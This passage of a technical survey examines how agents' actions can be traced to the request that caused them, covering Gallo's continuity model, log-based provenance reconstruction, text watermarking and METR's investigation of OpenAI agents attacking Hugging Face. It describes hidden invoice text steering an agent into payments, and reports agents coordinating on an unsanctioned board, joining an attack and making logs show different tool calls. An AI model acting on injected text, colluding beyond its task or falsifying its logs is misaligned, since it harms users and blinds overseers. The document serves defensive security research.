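Bucci and colleagues suggest a restriction, which they call continuity of execution, to prevent permissions from being mixed accidentally. The permissions fixed at the start of a multi-step computation could not be used with any others unless someone deliberately combined them. They expect this to reduce mistakes rather than stop a determined agent, which could still forward requests for others or share its credentials. A stricter form of the idea starts from the argument that a capability check covers only one hop.

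## Requiring each step to prove that it continues an earlier one

Checking Bob's capability confirms to the payments service that someone granted the right to pay invoice 17, but not that the agent is using that right in the work Bob gave it for. Nicola Gallo, a co-founder of the software company Nitro Agility, proposes that services check this as well. In his model, Provenance Identity Continuity (PIC), authority belongs to a piece of work instead of to whoever holds a credential. Each step of the work must prove that it continues the step before it, and it may have at most that step's authority. Gallo calls this Proof-of-Continuity.

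### Steps, authority contexts and valid transitions

An execution is a chain of steps, s₀ → s₁ → … → sₙ, each carried out by an executor. The chain begins when someone makes a request and selects which of their privileges the request may use. A privilege is again a pair (o, r), an operation o on a resource r. The selected set is C₀, the authority context of the origin. Each later step sᵢ has its own authority context, Cᵢ.

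Gallo writes PoR(sᵢ, sᵢ₊₁), short for "Proof of Relationship", when step sᵢ₊₁ is a valid causal continuation of step sᵢ in the same execution. The transition from one step to the next is valid when

PoR(sᵢ, sᵢ₊₁) and Cᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Cᵢ.

If every transition in the chain is valid, then

Cₙ ⊆ Cₙ₋₁ ⊆ … ⊆ C₀,

so every privilege in Cₙ was already in C₀. A privilege absent at the origin therefore cannot appear at any later step, however long the chain is. A privilege that one step drops cannot return either.

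Suppose Bob's request permits reading and paying invoice 17, while Alice's permits only reading it.

| Step | What happens | Bob's chain | Alice's chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | The company portal accepts the request | C₀ = {read, pay} | C₀ = {read} |
| s₁ | The accounts agent reads invoice 17 | C₁ = {read, pay} | C₁ = {read} |
| s₂ | The agent asks the payments service to pay | C₂ = {pay}, so the payment can go ahead | C₂ cannot contain "pay", so the service refuses |

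If hidden text in the invoice leads the agent to attempt a payment for Alice, the attempt fails at s₂, even if the agent has Bob's right to pay in the same memory, because that right is not in any authority context of Alice's chain. Gallo allows an executor to hold authority from many sources at once, as long as it never merges them.

C₀ covers what the requester may cause to happen, so Bob's chain can end in a bank transfer that he could not make himself. Since the bank may describe operations in its own terms, Gallo adds a translation T into those terms and requires Cᵢ₊₁ ⊆ T(Cᵢ). If the bank translates "pay invoice 17" as "make transfers from the company's account", the chain remains valid even though the authority is now far too broad. Gallo treats this as an error in the bank's policy that the model does not prevent.

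The model also covers work passed to a program that has not started yet. Suppose the portal puts Bob's request in a queue, and a worker program that starts an hour later picks it up. When the portal finishes its step, the worker has no key, so the portal cannot issue a credential bound to the worker's key. Under PIC, when the worker takes the request, it proves that it is continuing the portal's step. A new certificate in the worker's name would identify the worker, but not the request it is working on.

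The July paper defines PoR without constructing it. Gallo assumes that nobody can forge the evidence for it, and suggests trusted hardware or verifiable credentials as possible sources. But even unforgeable evidence can be misused if it is a token that came with Bob's request, because the agent can attach that token to a payment that Alice's request caused. The payments service's check would then pass even though PoR is false.

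### What a rule that ignores lineage cannot do

Gallo describes each use of a privilege by a triple (o, r, ℓ), where ℓ is the lineage that led to it. Let ℓ_A be the lineage that starts with Alice's request and ℓ_B the one that starts with Bob's. An authorization rule V gives each triple the verdict 1 (allow) or 0 (refuse). The rule is lineage-blind if changing ℓ never changes the verdict. For such a rule,

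V(pay, invoice 17, ℓ_A) = V(pay, invoice 17, ℓ_B).

A lineage-blind verdict depends only on the operation and the resource. These are the same in both cases, so the payments service must allow both payments or refuse both.

Gallo also proves a converse, that if a rule allows Bob's payment and refuses Alice's, its verdict must depend on some function g of the lineage with g(ℓ_A) ≠ g(ℓ_B). The transaction identifier in a Transaction Token can serve as such a function, and so can the name of a container that handles only one request. Gallo also includes nonces (values that a program uses only once), timestamps and tokens bound to a specific audience or context. In his terms, a rule that uses any of these is already "continuity-aware", whether the information is inside a token or sent alongside it.

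That classification is too broad. If the agent picks a random nonce for every message, the two messages differ, but the payments service still cannot tell which one Alice's request caused. Binding the token to an audience does not separate them, because both go to the payments service. The converse therefore gives only a necessary condition. The service has to read something about the lineage, and that information must also be true. In July Gallo called any such g "exactly a continuity mechanism". In the September sequel, *Beyond Proof of Possession*, Gallo (2026) states more cautiously that the result shows a need for finer information but does not by itself establish causal continuity.

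### The trade-off with an agent's own authority

The July paper uses the first of these theorems to show that no system can have all of the following properties:

- Its authorization rule is lineage-blind.
- An executor can hold authority of its own as well as the authority that came with a request.
- No request can cause an executor to use a privilege missing from the request's C₀.

To see why, suppose a system has all of these properties. The accounts agent can pay invoice 17 under a right that did not come from Alice, and Alice's request causes the agent to attempt the payment. A lineage-blind rule must treat this attempt like a payment that the agent makes properly, so it allows the attempt. Alice's request has then caused a payment outside the request's authority, which contradicts the last property.

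The argument assumes that the agent can use its right to pay. A payments service that refused every request would be lineage-blind and safe, but useless. Gallo acknowledges in the sequel that a rule can avoid all wrong approvals this way.

| What the company gives up | What happens |
|---|---|
| Executors with authority of their own | The accounts agent can use only what came with the current request |
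| Safety from confused deputies | Alice's request can trigger a payment that she may not cause |
| Lineage-blind checks | The payments service must obtain and check evidence of the request behind each action |

Gallo gives up lineage-blind checks rather than deny executors all authority of their own, which he considers impractical because real services legitimately keep some. This judgment seems too strong for many agents. A company that starts a separate copy of the accounts agent for each request comes close to the option he rejects, because Alice's copy never has a right to pay. The judgment fits better where one agent must work for many people at once, as in the Friday batch.

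### Keeping every action within its request's authority

The July theorems apply to steps inside a valid chain. They do not guarantee that everything a request causes will appear in that request's chain. The sequel adds this as a separate premise and proves a stronger theorem. Let q be a request and e an effect, meaning a change that matters for security, such as a payment:

If q caused e, and e exercises the privilege (o, r), then (o, r) ∈ C₀(q).

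Under the theorem, a request can cause only what its origin context permits, provided that two premises hold. The first, complete mediation, means here that every effect must pass a check that accepts it only if it is a valid step of the lineage the system assigns it to. The second, causal attribution, means that the system assigns every effect to the lineage of the request that caused it.

The proof combines these premises with the shrinking contexts. Suppose Alice's request did not permit paying invoice 17 but caused the payment anyway. Causal attribution implies that the payment is a step in the lineage of her request. Complete mediation implies that a check accepted the payment at that step, so (pay, invoice 17) was in the step's authority context. Every context in a valid chain is a subset of C₀, so Alice's request must have permitted the payment. This contradicts the assumption, so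 her request cannot have caused the payment.

Without complete mediation, the payment can bypass the check. Suppose the accounts agent still has the password for an old bank login that nobody deactivated. While the agent is working for Alice, hidden text leads it to pay invoice 17 through that login. The company's records may correctly attribute the payment to Alice's request, but no check stopped it.

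Without causal attribution, a service can check an action against the wrong chain. Suppose every payment goes through the payments service, but the agent presents a payment caused by Alice's request as the next step of Bob's request. The service finds "pay" in Bob's context and accepts the payment. Each component has applied its rule correctly, but the claim about what caused the payment was false.

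The theorem applies even if the agent has the privilege and obtained it properly. It also covers a case that Gallo's original definition of the confused deputy misses because that definition requires the user to lack the privilege. In that case, Bob is allowed to have invoices paid, but hidden text triggers the payment while the agent is summarizing the invoice for him. The sequel compares the action with the context of the particular request, so if Bob's request for a summary permitted only reading, the payment is outside that request's authority.

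Gallo and Radesca's April 2026 slides, *Provenance Identity Continuity (PIC)*, give a similar example. A customer lets an online service back up all her files, then asks it to summarize one document for a colleague. The service uses the token for the backup instead of the one for the summary, summarizes all her documents and sends out the result. Both tokens came from the same customer, so checking her identity doesn't reveal the error.

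The check must also apply to the resource the action actually affects. If the agent asks to pay "the latest invoice from this supplier", the payments service must identify that invoice before comparing the request with the authority context. Otherwise, a change in which invoice the phrase refers to could redirect the payment even if the message stays the same.

The sequel also limits who may carry out the next step in the chain. Each step has a condition ρᵢ on the pair of executors involved, and later steps may tighten the condition but not relax it (ρᵢ₊₁ ⇒ ρᵢ). For example, a company might require the agents that propose and approve a payment to act for different people. If an agent acting for Bob proposes to pay invoice 17, a second agent acting for Bob cannot approve it, even one with the right to approve payments. Authority contexts alone cannot express this rule, because both agents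 may have the same authority. The rule works only for adjacent steps, and extending it would require the chain to record who made the proposal. The theorem about requests does not depend on this addition.

### When the agent treats the payment as its own business

Causal attribution can fail even if the agent never uses Bob's authority. Suppose the company lets the accounts agent pay recurring bills, such as rent, on its own initiative. For these payments, the agent is the origin, and C₀ contains the agent's own right to pay invoices. While summarizing invoice 17 for Alice, the agent reads in a hidden line that the invoice is a recurring bill. It treats the invoice as one and starts a new chain to pay it.

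Every transition in the new chain is valid, and no step adds authority. The payments service accepts the payment because C₀ includes the agent's own right to pay. Alice's chain contains only the steps that read and summarized the invoice. But the agent would not have read the hidden line without her request, so her request contributed to a payment she had no right to cause.

Gallo listed this problem as unsolved in July, and in the sequel he gives Hardy's compiler as an example. The compiler used its own permission to write the billing file, as if doing its normal housekeeping. In PIC's terms, the compiler could open a valid chain of its own for that write.

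One response, which Gallo calls origination control, is to let only a gate independent of every executor open new chains, and to give executors no authority outside those chains. This stops the accounts agent from opening a payment chain on its own, but the agent can still ask the gate to open one. If the gate relies on the agent's explanation, it will open a chain for "routine payment of a recurring bill", and the payment will again belong to the wrong chain. Gallo therefore treats origination control as an aid to causal attribution, not a substitute for it.

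The company could close this route by having a calendar program start the recurring payments, so that the agent never asks the gate for one. A request could still affect a later payment by changing the list of bills that the program reads, and tracing causes through stored data requires other methods.

The sequel sketches a construction in which trusted checkpoints monitor the handoff from each step to the next. This supports causal attribution for handoffs that the checkpoints can observe. The incident that gave the confused deputy its name remains a hard case for Gallo's model. In that incident, the compiler passed on the user's file name as ordinary data and then acted with its own authority, so, as Gallo acknowledges, the construction alone may not link the write to the user's request.

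In October, Gallo revised this premise in *Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis* (2026), which replaces the single chain with a graph of events where one event can have several causes. COSS stands for Causally Ordered Security-State. Causal attribution now requires the graph to be complete, meaning that if a request caused an effect, the graph must contain a path from the request to the effect. Gallo states that the theorem does not cover causes missing from the graph. The graph can represent more kinds of execution than a chain, but somebody still has to find out what caused each payment and record it correctly.

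### What capability designers can reply

Gallo says capabilities solve the problem for a single call, but he argues that this protection ends when a program keeps a capability and uses it outside the request it came with.

An earlier formal result supports part of his argument. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) gave the first formal definition of freedom from confused deputy attacks in a programming language and showed that capabilities cannot prevent all of them. Capabilities block an attacker who hands the deputy a reference to a resource that the attacker may not use. They do not always help when the deputy already has the capability. According to Gallo's account of the paper, the attacker may then control a value that the deputy writes, or a condition that decides which write takes place. Alice's invoice is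 an example of the second case, since the agent already has Bob's capability and the hidden text determines whether the agent uses it.

Rajani and colleagues also studied a system that tracks every influence on each value, including influence through conditions. It prevents all the attacks that fit their definition, but only in a small programming language built for the purpose. A language model would be much harder to track this way because it processes all its input together.

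Supporters of capabilities can answer that a well-designed deputy never gets into this position. A contributor to the mailing-list thread *Confused deputy* explains that a deputy is safe if it specifies resources only with capabilities. The contributor admits that many ordinary deputies do not meet this severe restriction, although most of them are safe in practice. The contributor's rule of thumb is that a deputy is probably safe if it avoids rights amplification, which means combining capabilities to gain authority that none of them gives alone. The accounts agent could follow this rule and still misuse Bob's capability, because it would not need to combine that capability with anything.

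They can also answer that a capability can contain the lineage itself. If Bob issues a new capability for each request and includes the request's identifier, the payments service has the information Gallo wants it to read. Gallo accepts this, noting in the July paper that a macaroon with a suitable caveat can tie its use to a request. In the sequel, he counts any capability system as compatible with PIC, whatever its token format, if it reliably establishes that each step continues the one before it and enforces his limits on authority and executors.

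The remaining disagreement is about what a delegation chain proves. Gallo argues that a record of how authority passed from one party to another does not automatically show what caused a particular action. For example, Bob's UCAN delegations correctly show that the company gave authority to Bob and that Bob gave some of it to the agent, even when Alice's request led the agent to use that authority.

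He is right, but a continuity token has the same weakness if the agent keeps it and decides when to attach it. In either design, something other than the model has to track which request led to each call. Who produced the link to the request, and how, matters more for the payments service than whether it receives a capability or a proof of continuity.

### The strength of the results so far

Several of Gallo's results follow almost directly from his definitions. For example, he defines a valid transition as one that does not expand authority, then proves that a chain of valid transitions does not expand authority. He partly acknowledges this, writing of a similar lemma in the sequel that "the result is close to its definition". He considers the substance of the model to be its combination of authority, executors and causal history. He also notes that narrowing authority along a chain is not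 new. In July he named history-based access control, which Martín Abadi and Cédric Fournet proposed in 2003, as the closest earlier work. In that approach, a program's rights depend on which code has already run.

The theorem about requests is more useful, mainly because it makes its premises explicit. A designer can ask separately whether any payment can avoid the check and whether any payment can end up in the wrong chain. But causal attribution assumes what the payments service needs to establish about Alice and Bob, namely which request caused the payment. The theorem shows what follows once that is known, but other mechanisms have to establish it.

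Gallo and Radesca founded Nitro Agility, which has an interest in the model's success. They told an audience in April that PIC makes the confused deputy "inexpressible". The later papers support the narrower claim that a valid chain cannot contain a confused deputy, and that a real system can exclude the problem only if it also meets the premises about mediation and attribution. Nitro Agility maintains the reference software, *PIC Protocol*, and labeled version 0.1.2 "Experimental". Gallo reports in the sequel that a newer implementation, PIC-X, does not establish causal attribution by itself.

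Independent assessments are hard to find. Gallo thanks the capability researcher Karp for helping to stress-test the ideas, but says this does not imply Karp's endorsement. According to the April slides, the overhead is a single network round trip, comparable to a call to an authorization server, and a joint paper with CNR/ICAR, an institute of Italy's National Research Council, was planned to test the model in practice. Gallo's three papers from July to October contain proofs and worked examples but no experiments, so they do not show how often a real agent would attach an action to the wrong chain.

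## Reconstructing the origin afterwards from logs and text

All the approaches so far need something in place before the action happens, such as a container for each request or a signed token. Many companies run agents without any of this. When an agent makes a wrong payment, the company still has to find out whose request caused it, so that it can recover the money and fix the fault.

Designers also cannot prepare lineage for interactions they do not expect. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without OpenAI's knowledge, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had meant to isolate these agents from one another, so it had no reason to give them a shared identifier to pass along. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes how the company reconstructed their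 activity afterwards and had outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, check key findings.

An investigator can also use evidence that the payments service never receives, such as the agent's prompts and the logs of several organizations. If the accounts agent attached Bob's token to Alice's action, every check at the payments service passed, but the prompt that led to the payment may still show Alice's request and the hidden text in her invoice. Reconstruction comes too late to stop the payment, but it can reveal that the lineage record was false from the start.

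### Dependence explosion and execution units

Investigators of computer break-ins have used logs to trace the origin of an attack for decades. An operating system can log each time a process reads a file, receives network data or writes something. Starting from a suspicious file, an investigator finds the process that wrote it, then everything that process had read, and so on back to the origin.

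Reconstructing the origin from logs works badly for a long-running process, because the log does not record what happens inside the process, and any output might depend on any earlier input. Suppose the accounts agent is one process that receives 500 requests in a day and makes one payment after each. There are 500 true links between requests and payments, but the log is consistent with 125,250 possible links (1 + 2 + … + 500). If other processes then read what the agent wrote, the false links multiply. Security researchers call this dependence explosion.

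Kyu Hyung Lee, Xiangyu Zhang and Dongyan Xu published a remedy called BEEP in 2013. They observed that long-running programs spend most of their time in a loop, and that each pass through the loop usually handles one request. BEEP finds such loops in the compiled program and adds instructions that log the start and end of each pass. The investigator can then link each output only to the inputs from the same pass. In the example, this leaves the 500 true links.

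Some requests span more than one unit. For example, a web server may accept a request in one loop and put it in a queue, and a second loop then takes it from the queue. BEEP therefore also looks for the instructions that pass data between units through memory, and logs those links. It finds these instructions by running the program on sample workloads, so it can miss links that the samples don't trigger. To improve unit boundaries, the later system MPI (2017) has developers mark the data structure that represents a task, such as a browser tab, and OmegaLog (2020) uses the messages that programs already write to their own logs.

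An agent's program also runs in a loop, but each pass usually covers a single call to the model or a tool, and a request may need dozens of passes. While a call for Alice's request is pending, the program works on Bob's request. The investigator therefore has to group many passes by request, which is possible only if the log includes a conversation identifier or something similar.

Agents are in one respect easier to trace than the programs BEEP was built for, because a language model generally keeps nothing from one call to the next. The program has to send it the relevant conversation each time, so a complete log of model calls contains everything that could have influenced each reply, apart from the model's training. If Alice's material and Bob's never appear in the same prompt, the investigator can separate the two requests without analyzing the program's memory.

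When both requests are in one prompt, dependence explosion returns inside a single model call, because no loop inside the model corresponds to one request. Partitioning also depends on the agent's program logging the boundaries between units correctly. An attacker who controls that program can log the end of Alice's unit early and make the payment in Bob's.

### Implicit Execution Tracing

Sometimes an auditor has only the text and no logs, for example because someone copied an agent's report into an email or a company refuses to share its traces. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes Implicit Execution Tracing (IET), which puts a hidden statistical signal, or watermark, into each agent's text. An auditor can later work out from the text alone which agent wrote which part.

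A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it scores every token in its vocabulary, and the program picks one at random, favoring high scores. IET changes the scores slightly, using a secret key for each agent.

1. Before each token, the program shuffles the vocabulary into an order that depends on the agent's key and the preceding text.
2. It adds a fixed wave-shaped pattern to the scores in that order, which makes some tokens slightly more likely and others slightly less. It then restores the normal order and picks a token as usual.
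3. The auditor has a registry of all the keys. For the token at position *j* and each agent *a*, the auditor repeats the shuffle and looks up the value of the pattern at that token, *x*ⱼ(*a*). These values average above zero for the agent that wrote the text and about zero for the others.
4. Single tokens are too noisy to identify an agent, so the auditor averages over a window of *w* tokens: *f*(*t*, *a*) = (*x*ₜ(*a*) + … + *x*ₜ₊𝓌₋₁(*a*)) / *w*. Nian and colleagues use *w* = 64.
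5. To find where one agent's text ends, the auditor computes the highest agent's lead over the second highest in each window. The lead shrinks when a window covers text from two agents. The auditor keeps a running total of how far the lead departs from its average, and places a boundary where that total is farthest from zero, provided it exceeds a threshold.
6. The auditor assigns each segment to the agent whose signal dominates it.

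Nian and colleagues tested this on conversations between four, five or six agents arranged in a star, chain or tree, with 484 samples for each of the nine combinations. All agents ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. The table shows the range of results across the nine combinations.

| Method | Tokens assigned to the right agent |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini or DeepSeek-V3.1, asked to divide the text between the agents | 19–32% |
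| Three programs that split text at separators or changes of vocabulary | 35–71% |
| A statistical model that compares the text with a profile of each agent and expects few changes of speaker | 73–77% |
| Two earlier watermarks, adapted to use one key per agent | 74–84% |
| IET | 82–87% |

The language models did little better than guessing, which would get 25% right with four agents and 17% with six. Most of the gain comes from having a watermark at all, since IET beat the better of the two earlier watermarks by only 2.4 to 6.5 percentage points.

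The signal survived moderate editing. Cutting a quarter of the text lowered accuracy by 0.6%, translating it into French and back by 2.4%, translating it into Chinese and back by 5.3%, and replacing a tenth of the segments with unmarked text by 5.6%. The auditor already knew the true boundaries in these tests, so the figures show only how well step 6 withstands editing. Nian and colleagues found no significant loss of quality on two sets of 100 arithmetic and school mathematics problems, although tests that small could miss a modest loss.

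IET depends on every agent applying its own key honestly. Nian and colleagues leave deliberate removal and forgery of the signal out of scope, so IET offers little protection against an agent that an attacker controls.

IET identifies the agent but not the request, because the accounts agent uses one key for all its work. A company could give each execution its own key. One result suggests that this might work on a small scale, since accuracy fell only from 86.3% to 86.0% when the registry held 12 keys for a conversation between four agents. But a registry with a key for every request would soon hold thousands, and nobody has tested one that large. The message "pay invoice 17" also has far too few tokens to hide a signal, and an agent that must use a fixed format has almost no choice of words.

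### Finding the agent and step behind a failure

Knowing which agent wrote each log entry is not enough to identify which one made the mistake. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) gave AI models the task of identifying, from the log of a failed run, the agent responsible and the step at which it went wrong. Its benchmark, Who&When, draws on 127 multi-agent systems. It contains 184 logs labeled by human experts, according to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026). Of these, 126 come from automatically generated systems and 58 from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system.

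The step to find is the earliest one whose error ultimately makes the system fail, in the definition of *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026). Naming the agent is easier, because an agent usually acts several times in a run and any of its steps will do. Nian and colleagues report these results for the benchmark's three original methods on intact logs:

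| How the model reads the log | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 54.3% | 12.5% |
| One step at a time, judging each | 35.2% | 25.5% |
| By repeatedly choosing the half that contains the error | 44.1% | 24.0% |

Even the best of these methods misses the right step about three times in four. They also depend heavily on knowing which agent did what. When Nian and colleagues removed the agents' names, the share of agents identified correctly fell to 4.2% for the first method and to zero for the other two. Restoring the names with IET raised it to between 21.5% and 24.5%.

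Researchers in 2026 have tried to improve both the methods and the test. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* presents CHIEF, which organizes the log into a graph of causes before looking for the error, and compares it with eight other approaches. One of these is AgenTracer, a small model trained on counterfactual replays, in which researchers change one step of a recorded run and rerun the rest to see whether the outcome changes. An investigator could test invoice 17 this way by removing the hidden line from the prompt and calling the model many times. If the attempts to pay stop, the hidden line very probably caused them. This is better evidence than a model's analysis of a log, but it requires the full prompt and access to the same model.

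*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) questions whether a failure always has a single correct attribution. Its benchmark, MP-Bench, has 289 expert-labeled cases and allows several defensible attributions for one failure. Two earlier datasets are much larger, with 2,500 and 9,500 cases, but their labels are less reliable because software produced them. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) also reports a more lenient score that accepts an answer within a fixed number of steps of the right one. That may be enough for a programmer looking for a bug, but it is less useful in the Alice and Bob case, where the neighboring step in an interleaved log may belong to the other person's request.

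These methods address a somewhat different problem from the one the payments service faces. Who&When starts from a system that was given one task and failed at it, so every step belongs to the same request. A payment that Alice's request triggered may also contain no error for such a method to flag, since the agent paid the right supplier the right amount.

### Recording provenance as a graph

Investigators can trace an action more easily if the system records how steps are related as it runs. PROV-AGENT, which Renan Souza and colleagues presented in 2025, does this for scientific workflows that include AI agents. It extends PROV, a W3C standard for describing entities (such as files), activities and the agents responsible for them. PROV-AGENT adds prompts, model replies and tool calls to the workflow's graph, so a scientist can trace a bad result back through the agent's decision to the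 data behind it.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, reviewed 71 works on such records, including PROV-AGENT. They distinguish what influenced an action from what supports it. For example, a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without justifying it. An investigator asking whose request caused the payment needs a record of influence, but most work on citing sources records support.

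Wang and colleagues also classify records by who or what produced them and by how well they are protected against changes. They found few systems that reported tamper-evident or attested traces, and no benchmark that tests the whole chain from an agent's sources to its final action. Their selection started from 15 chosen works and followed citations, so they may have missed some systems or benchmarks. If they are right, the agent's operator, and perhaps the agent itself, could have altered most of the agent logs available to an investigator.

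### METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents

The investigators of the attack on Hugging Face had good access but imperfect records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days at OpenAI by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. About 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

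The investigators' two main records were a copy of the board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing the actions and reasoning of one agent run. Agents chose their own names on the board, and anyone could post under any name. At first the investigators were not sure that a name always referred to the same agent, and they mistook one agent's name for a phase of a project.

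To attribute a message, the investigators had AI agents search the transcripts for the tool call that wrote it. This worked better when the transcripts were more complete. With an early set of about 285 transcripts, they tried to identify which agents wrote 15 messages about the attack and succeeded for three. OpenAI later identified the agents behind six of the 15 using the same set. With the full set, the investigators took a random sample of 100 messages and traced 93 to the exact tool call. They matched six more to an agent without finding the tool call, and could not match one to any agent. If the AI agents' matches were correct, the sample implies that roughly 86% to 97% of all messages could be traced to an exact tool call.

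Most of the gaps came from missing records of the agents' activity. Some transcripts ended before the agent's last message, and environment resets had erased parts of others. One agent reasoned about seeing messages under its name that it did not remember sending.

The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the time. They checked the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating each from its neighbors. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. An error of minutes hardly affects an account of a four-day attack, but it would make the times useless for separating two requests that an agent handled within the same minute.

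In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had made the log show a different tool call from the one that ran. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

The investigators also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. It made errors that they sometimes took a while to notice. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators. The rest had run on an internal research model that OpenAI had since deactivated, so the investigators could not replay those agents' decisions.

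On July 13, one agent reported that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted action. Agents then began to publish public keys and sign important messages. By the end of that day, 19 agents had signed 429 messages, less than 1% of those on the board. A signature showed that a message came from whoever had first claimed the name. At least one agent seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

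Each transcript covered one run on one assigned task, so identifying the agent also identified its starting instruction. That instruction did not explain the attack, because nobody had asked for one, and the agents had taken on work from each other. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received assignments that originated with a single coordinating agent, some of them through intermediaries. To trace this influence, the investigators had an AI model pick out the most important messages that each agent wrote and read, match writers with readers, and rate how much each message changed what its reader did. This produced a database of about 110,000 seemingly distinct messages, more than the board contained, partly because it included failed attempts to post. METR could therefore say with some confidence who wrote a given message, but its account of which messages led an agent to act depends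 on another model's interpretation of the transcripts.

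## What the receiving party still has to trust

Some of the agents METR investigated made their logs show a different tool call from the one that ran. A payments service faces a similar problem before it acts, because most evidence of an action's provenance (where it came from and by which steps) originates with the agent that took the action. Designers disagree about whether a receiving party can verify provenance without relying on that agent.

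### Signed statements that are false or incomplete

A statement with a valid signature can still be false. If hidden text in Alice's invoice triggers a payment and a bookkeeping error leads the accounts agent to sign the payment as Bob's, a stronger algorithm or a better protected key would not help, because the error came before the signing.

A signed record can also mislead by leaving something out. Suppose the agent sends the payments service a history with three entries: Bob asked for invoice 17 to be paid, the agent looked up the supplier's account number, and the agent requested the payment. All three are true, but the agent has left out that it read the hidden instruction while working for Alice, and that the instruction made it pay before the goods arrived. A hash chain would not expose the gap, because the agent never wrote the missing entry.

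One remedy is to get each fact from a party that knows it firsthand. In *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026), independent services each check one precondition of an action, such as whether the goods have arrived, and sign the result with their own keys. Each signed statement includes an expiry time and the identifier of the proposed action, so the agent cannot reuse a statement it obtained for another action. The identifier does not show which request led the agent to propose the action. To confirm that link, a component outside the agent would have to observe both the request going in and the action coming out.

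### The boundary-witnessed checkpoint

Gallo's September paper describes such a component, which he calls a boundary. It accepts or refuses each step of an execution. When it accepts a step, it signs a checkpoint that the boundary for the next step can verify. His theorems assume there is proof that one step continues another, and the checkpoint is meant to supply it.

Suppose a supervisor program runs the accounts agent in a sandbox, an environment that the supervisor controls, and acts as the boundary when the agent takes up Bob's request. The supervisor's checkpoint has these fields:

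| Field | Content in this example |
|---|---|
| Previous checkpoint | A hash that identifies the portal's checkpoint for Bob's request |
| Step | A hash that commits the supervisor to the state of the agent's step |
| Lineage identifier | The value fixed when the portal accepted Bob's request |
| Authority context | Read and pay invoice 17 |
| Condition on executors | Which kinds of executor may carry out the next step |
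| Executor's profile | Facts about the agent, such as its organization and role |
| Nonce | A value used once, which distinguishes otherwise identical steps |

The hash that identifies a checkpoint covers these fields and the name of the boundary, but not the signature. Some signature schemes allow several valid signatures on the same content, so including the signature could give one checkpoint several identifiers.

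Before signing, the supervisor has to make five checks:

1. The portal's checkpoint is genuine and has the same lineage identifier.
2. No accepted step has already used that checkpoint as its predecessor.
3. The supervisor has observed the agent's step take up the work that the portal passed on.
4. The supervisor has identified the agent and established its profile.
5. The step has no more authority than the one before it, the agent meets the previous condition on executors, and the new condition is no looser.

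When the agent requests the payment, the payments service is the next boundary and makes the same checks. If the payment continues Alice's checkpoint, the authority context contains only "read", so the service refuses the payment.

A checkpoint is sound evidence only under seven assumptions, which Gallo lists. In plain words:

1. Nobody can forge a boundary's signature or find two inputs with the same hash, and verifiers have the boundaries' real public keys.
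2. Boundaries make all the checks correctly and keep a record of the checkpoints already used.
3. A boundary can see for itself which work a step takes up, and a step that takes up some work really does continue it.
4. A boundary can identify an executor and establish its profile without asking the executor to prove control of a key.
5. Any evidence about relationships between executors, such as which one supervises another, is reliable.
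6. Each checkpoint has at most one accepted successor, and no boundary reuses a nonce.
7. The first checkpoint is true, so the request, its authority and the profile of its executor are what the checkpoint states.

On the last of these, Gallo writes that "a valid signature alone does not establish it."

In this design, the executor no longer has to prove anything, but the receiving party has to trust the boundary, which holds the signing key and relies on what it observes. In one arrangement Gallo suggests, the boundary starts the executor from software it has measured and identifies the executor from the boundary's own launch record. In the other, the boundary runs alongside the executor, for example as a sandbox supervisor or as a proxy that handles all the executor's input, and delivers the work directly. If the boundary instead recognized the executor by a key that the executor held,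 the evidence would depend on the executor again.

For Alice and Bob, attributing a step to the right request depends on the assumption that the step continues the work it takes up. If the agent handles both requests in one sandbox, the supervisor has delivered both pieces of work to it, so the agent can present a payment that Alice's request caused as the next step of Bob's work. The assumption would be false for that step even though the protocol was followed at every boundary.

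If each request had its own sandbox, the supervisor would deliver only Alice's work to Alice's sandbox, so the agent there would have none of Bob's work to continue. The checkpoint would then carry reliable evidence, but that evidence would come from the isolation. Gallo makes a similar, more general point that the construction lets others verify what was observed at a boundary but cannot supply causal information that was missing there. He also calls his security argument a proof sketch and does not prove that a real system can satisfy all seven assumptions at once.

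### PIC-X v0.2.3

PIC-X, an open-source implementation of Gallo's model, works differently from the checkpoint construction. An executor proposes the next step and signs it with its own key. A central service, called the realm, verifies that a trusted party has vouched for the executor's key, that the proposal refers to the exact previous checkpoint, and that authority has not grown. The realm then issues a token containing the next checkpoint.

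Gallo compared version 0.2.3 with his model on September 25, 2026, and is candid about the gaps:

- PIC-X does not observe handoffs. Any approved executor that gets hold of a token and meets its conditions can continue the work, whether or not anyone passed the token to it.
- It does not tie a checkpoint to the request it continues. The software has a place for such a check, but PIC-X sets it to accept everything.
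- It does not check for revocation. A checkpoint works until its lineage expires or the realm stops publishing the key that signed it.
- Its tokens do not specify which service may receive them, so among approved executors they work much like bearer tokens.

The accounts agent could therefore continue Bob's work with a payment that Alice's request had caused, and the realm would sign the result. Confusingly, "Proof of Relationship" in PIC-X means the evidence that identifies the executor, not evidence that one step continues another.

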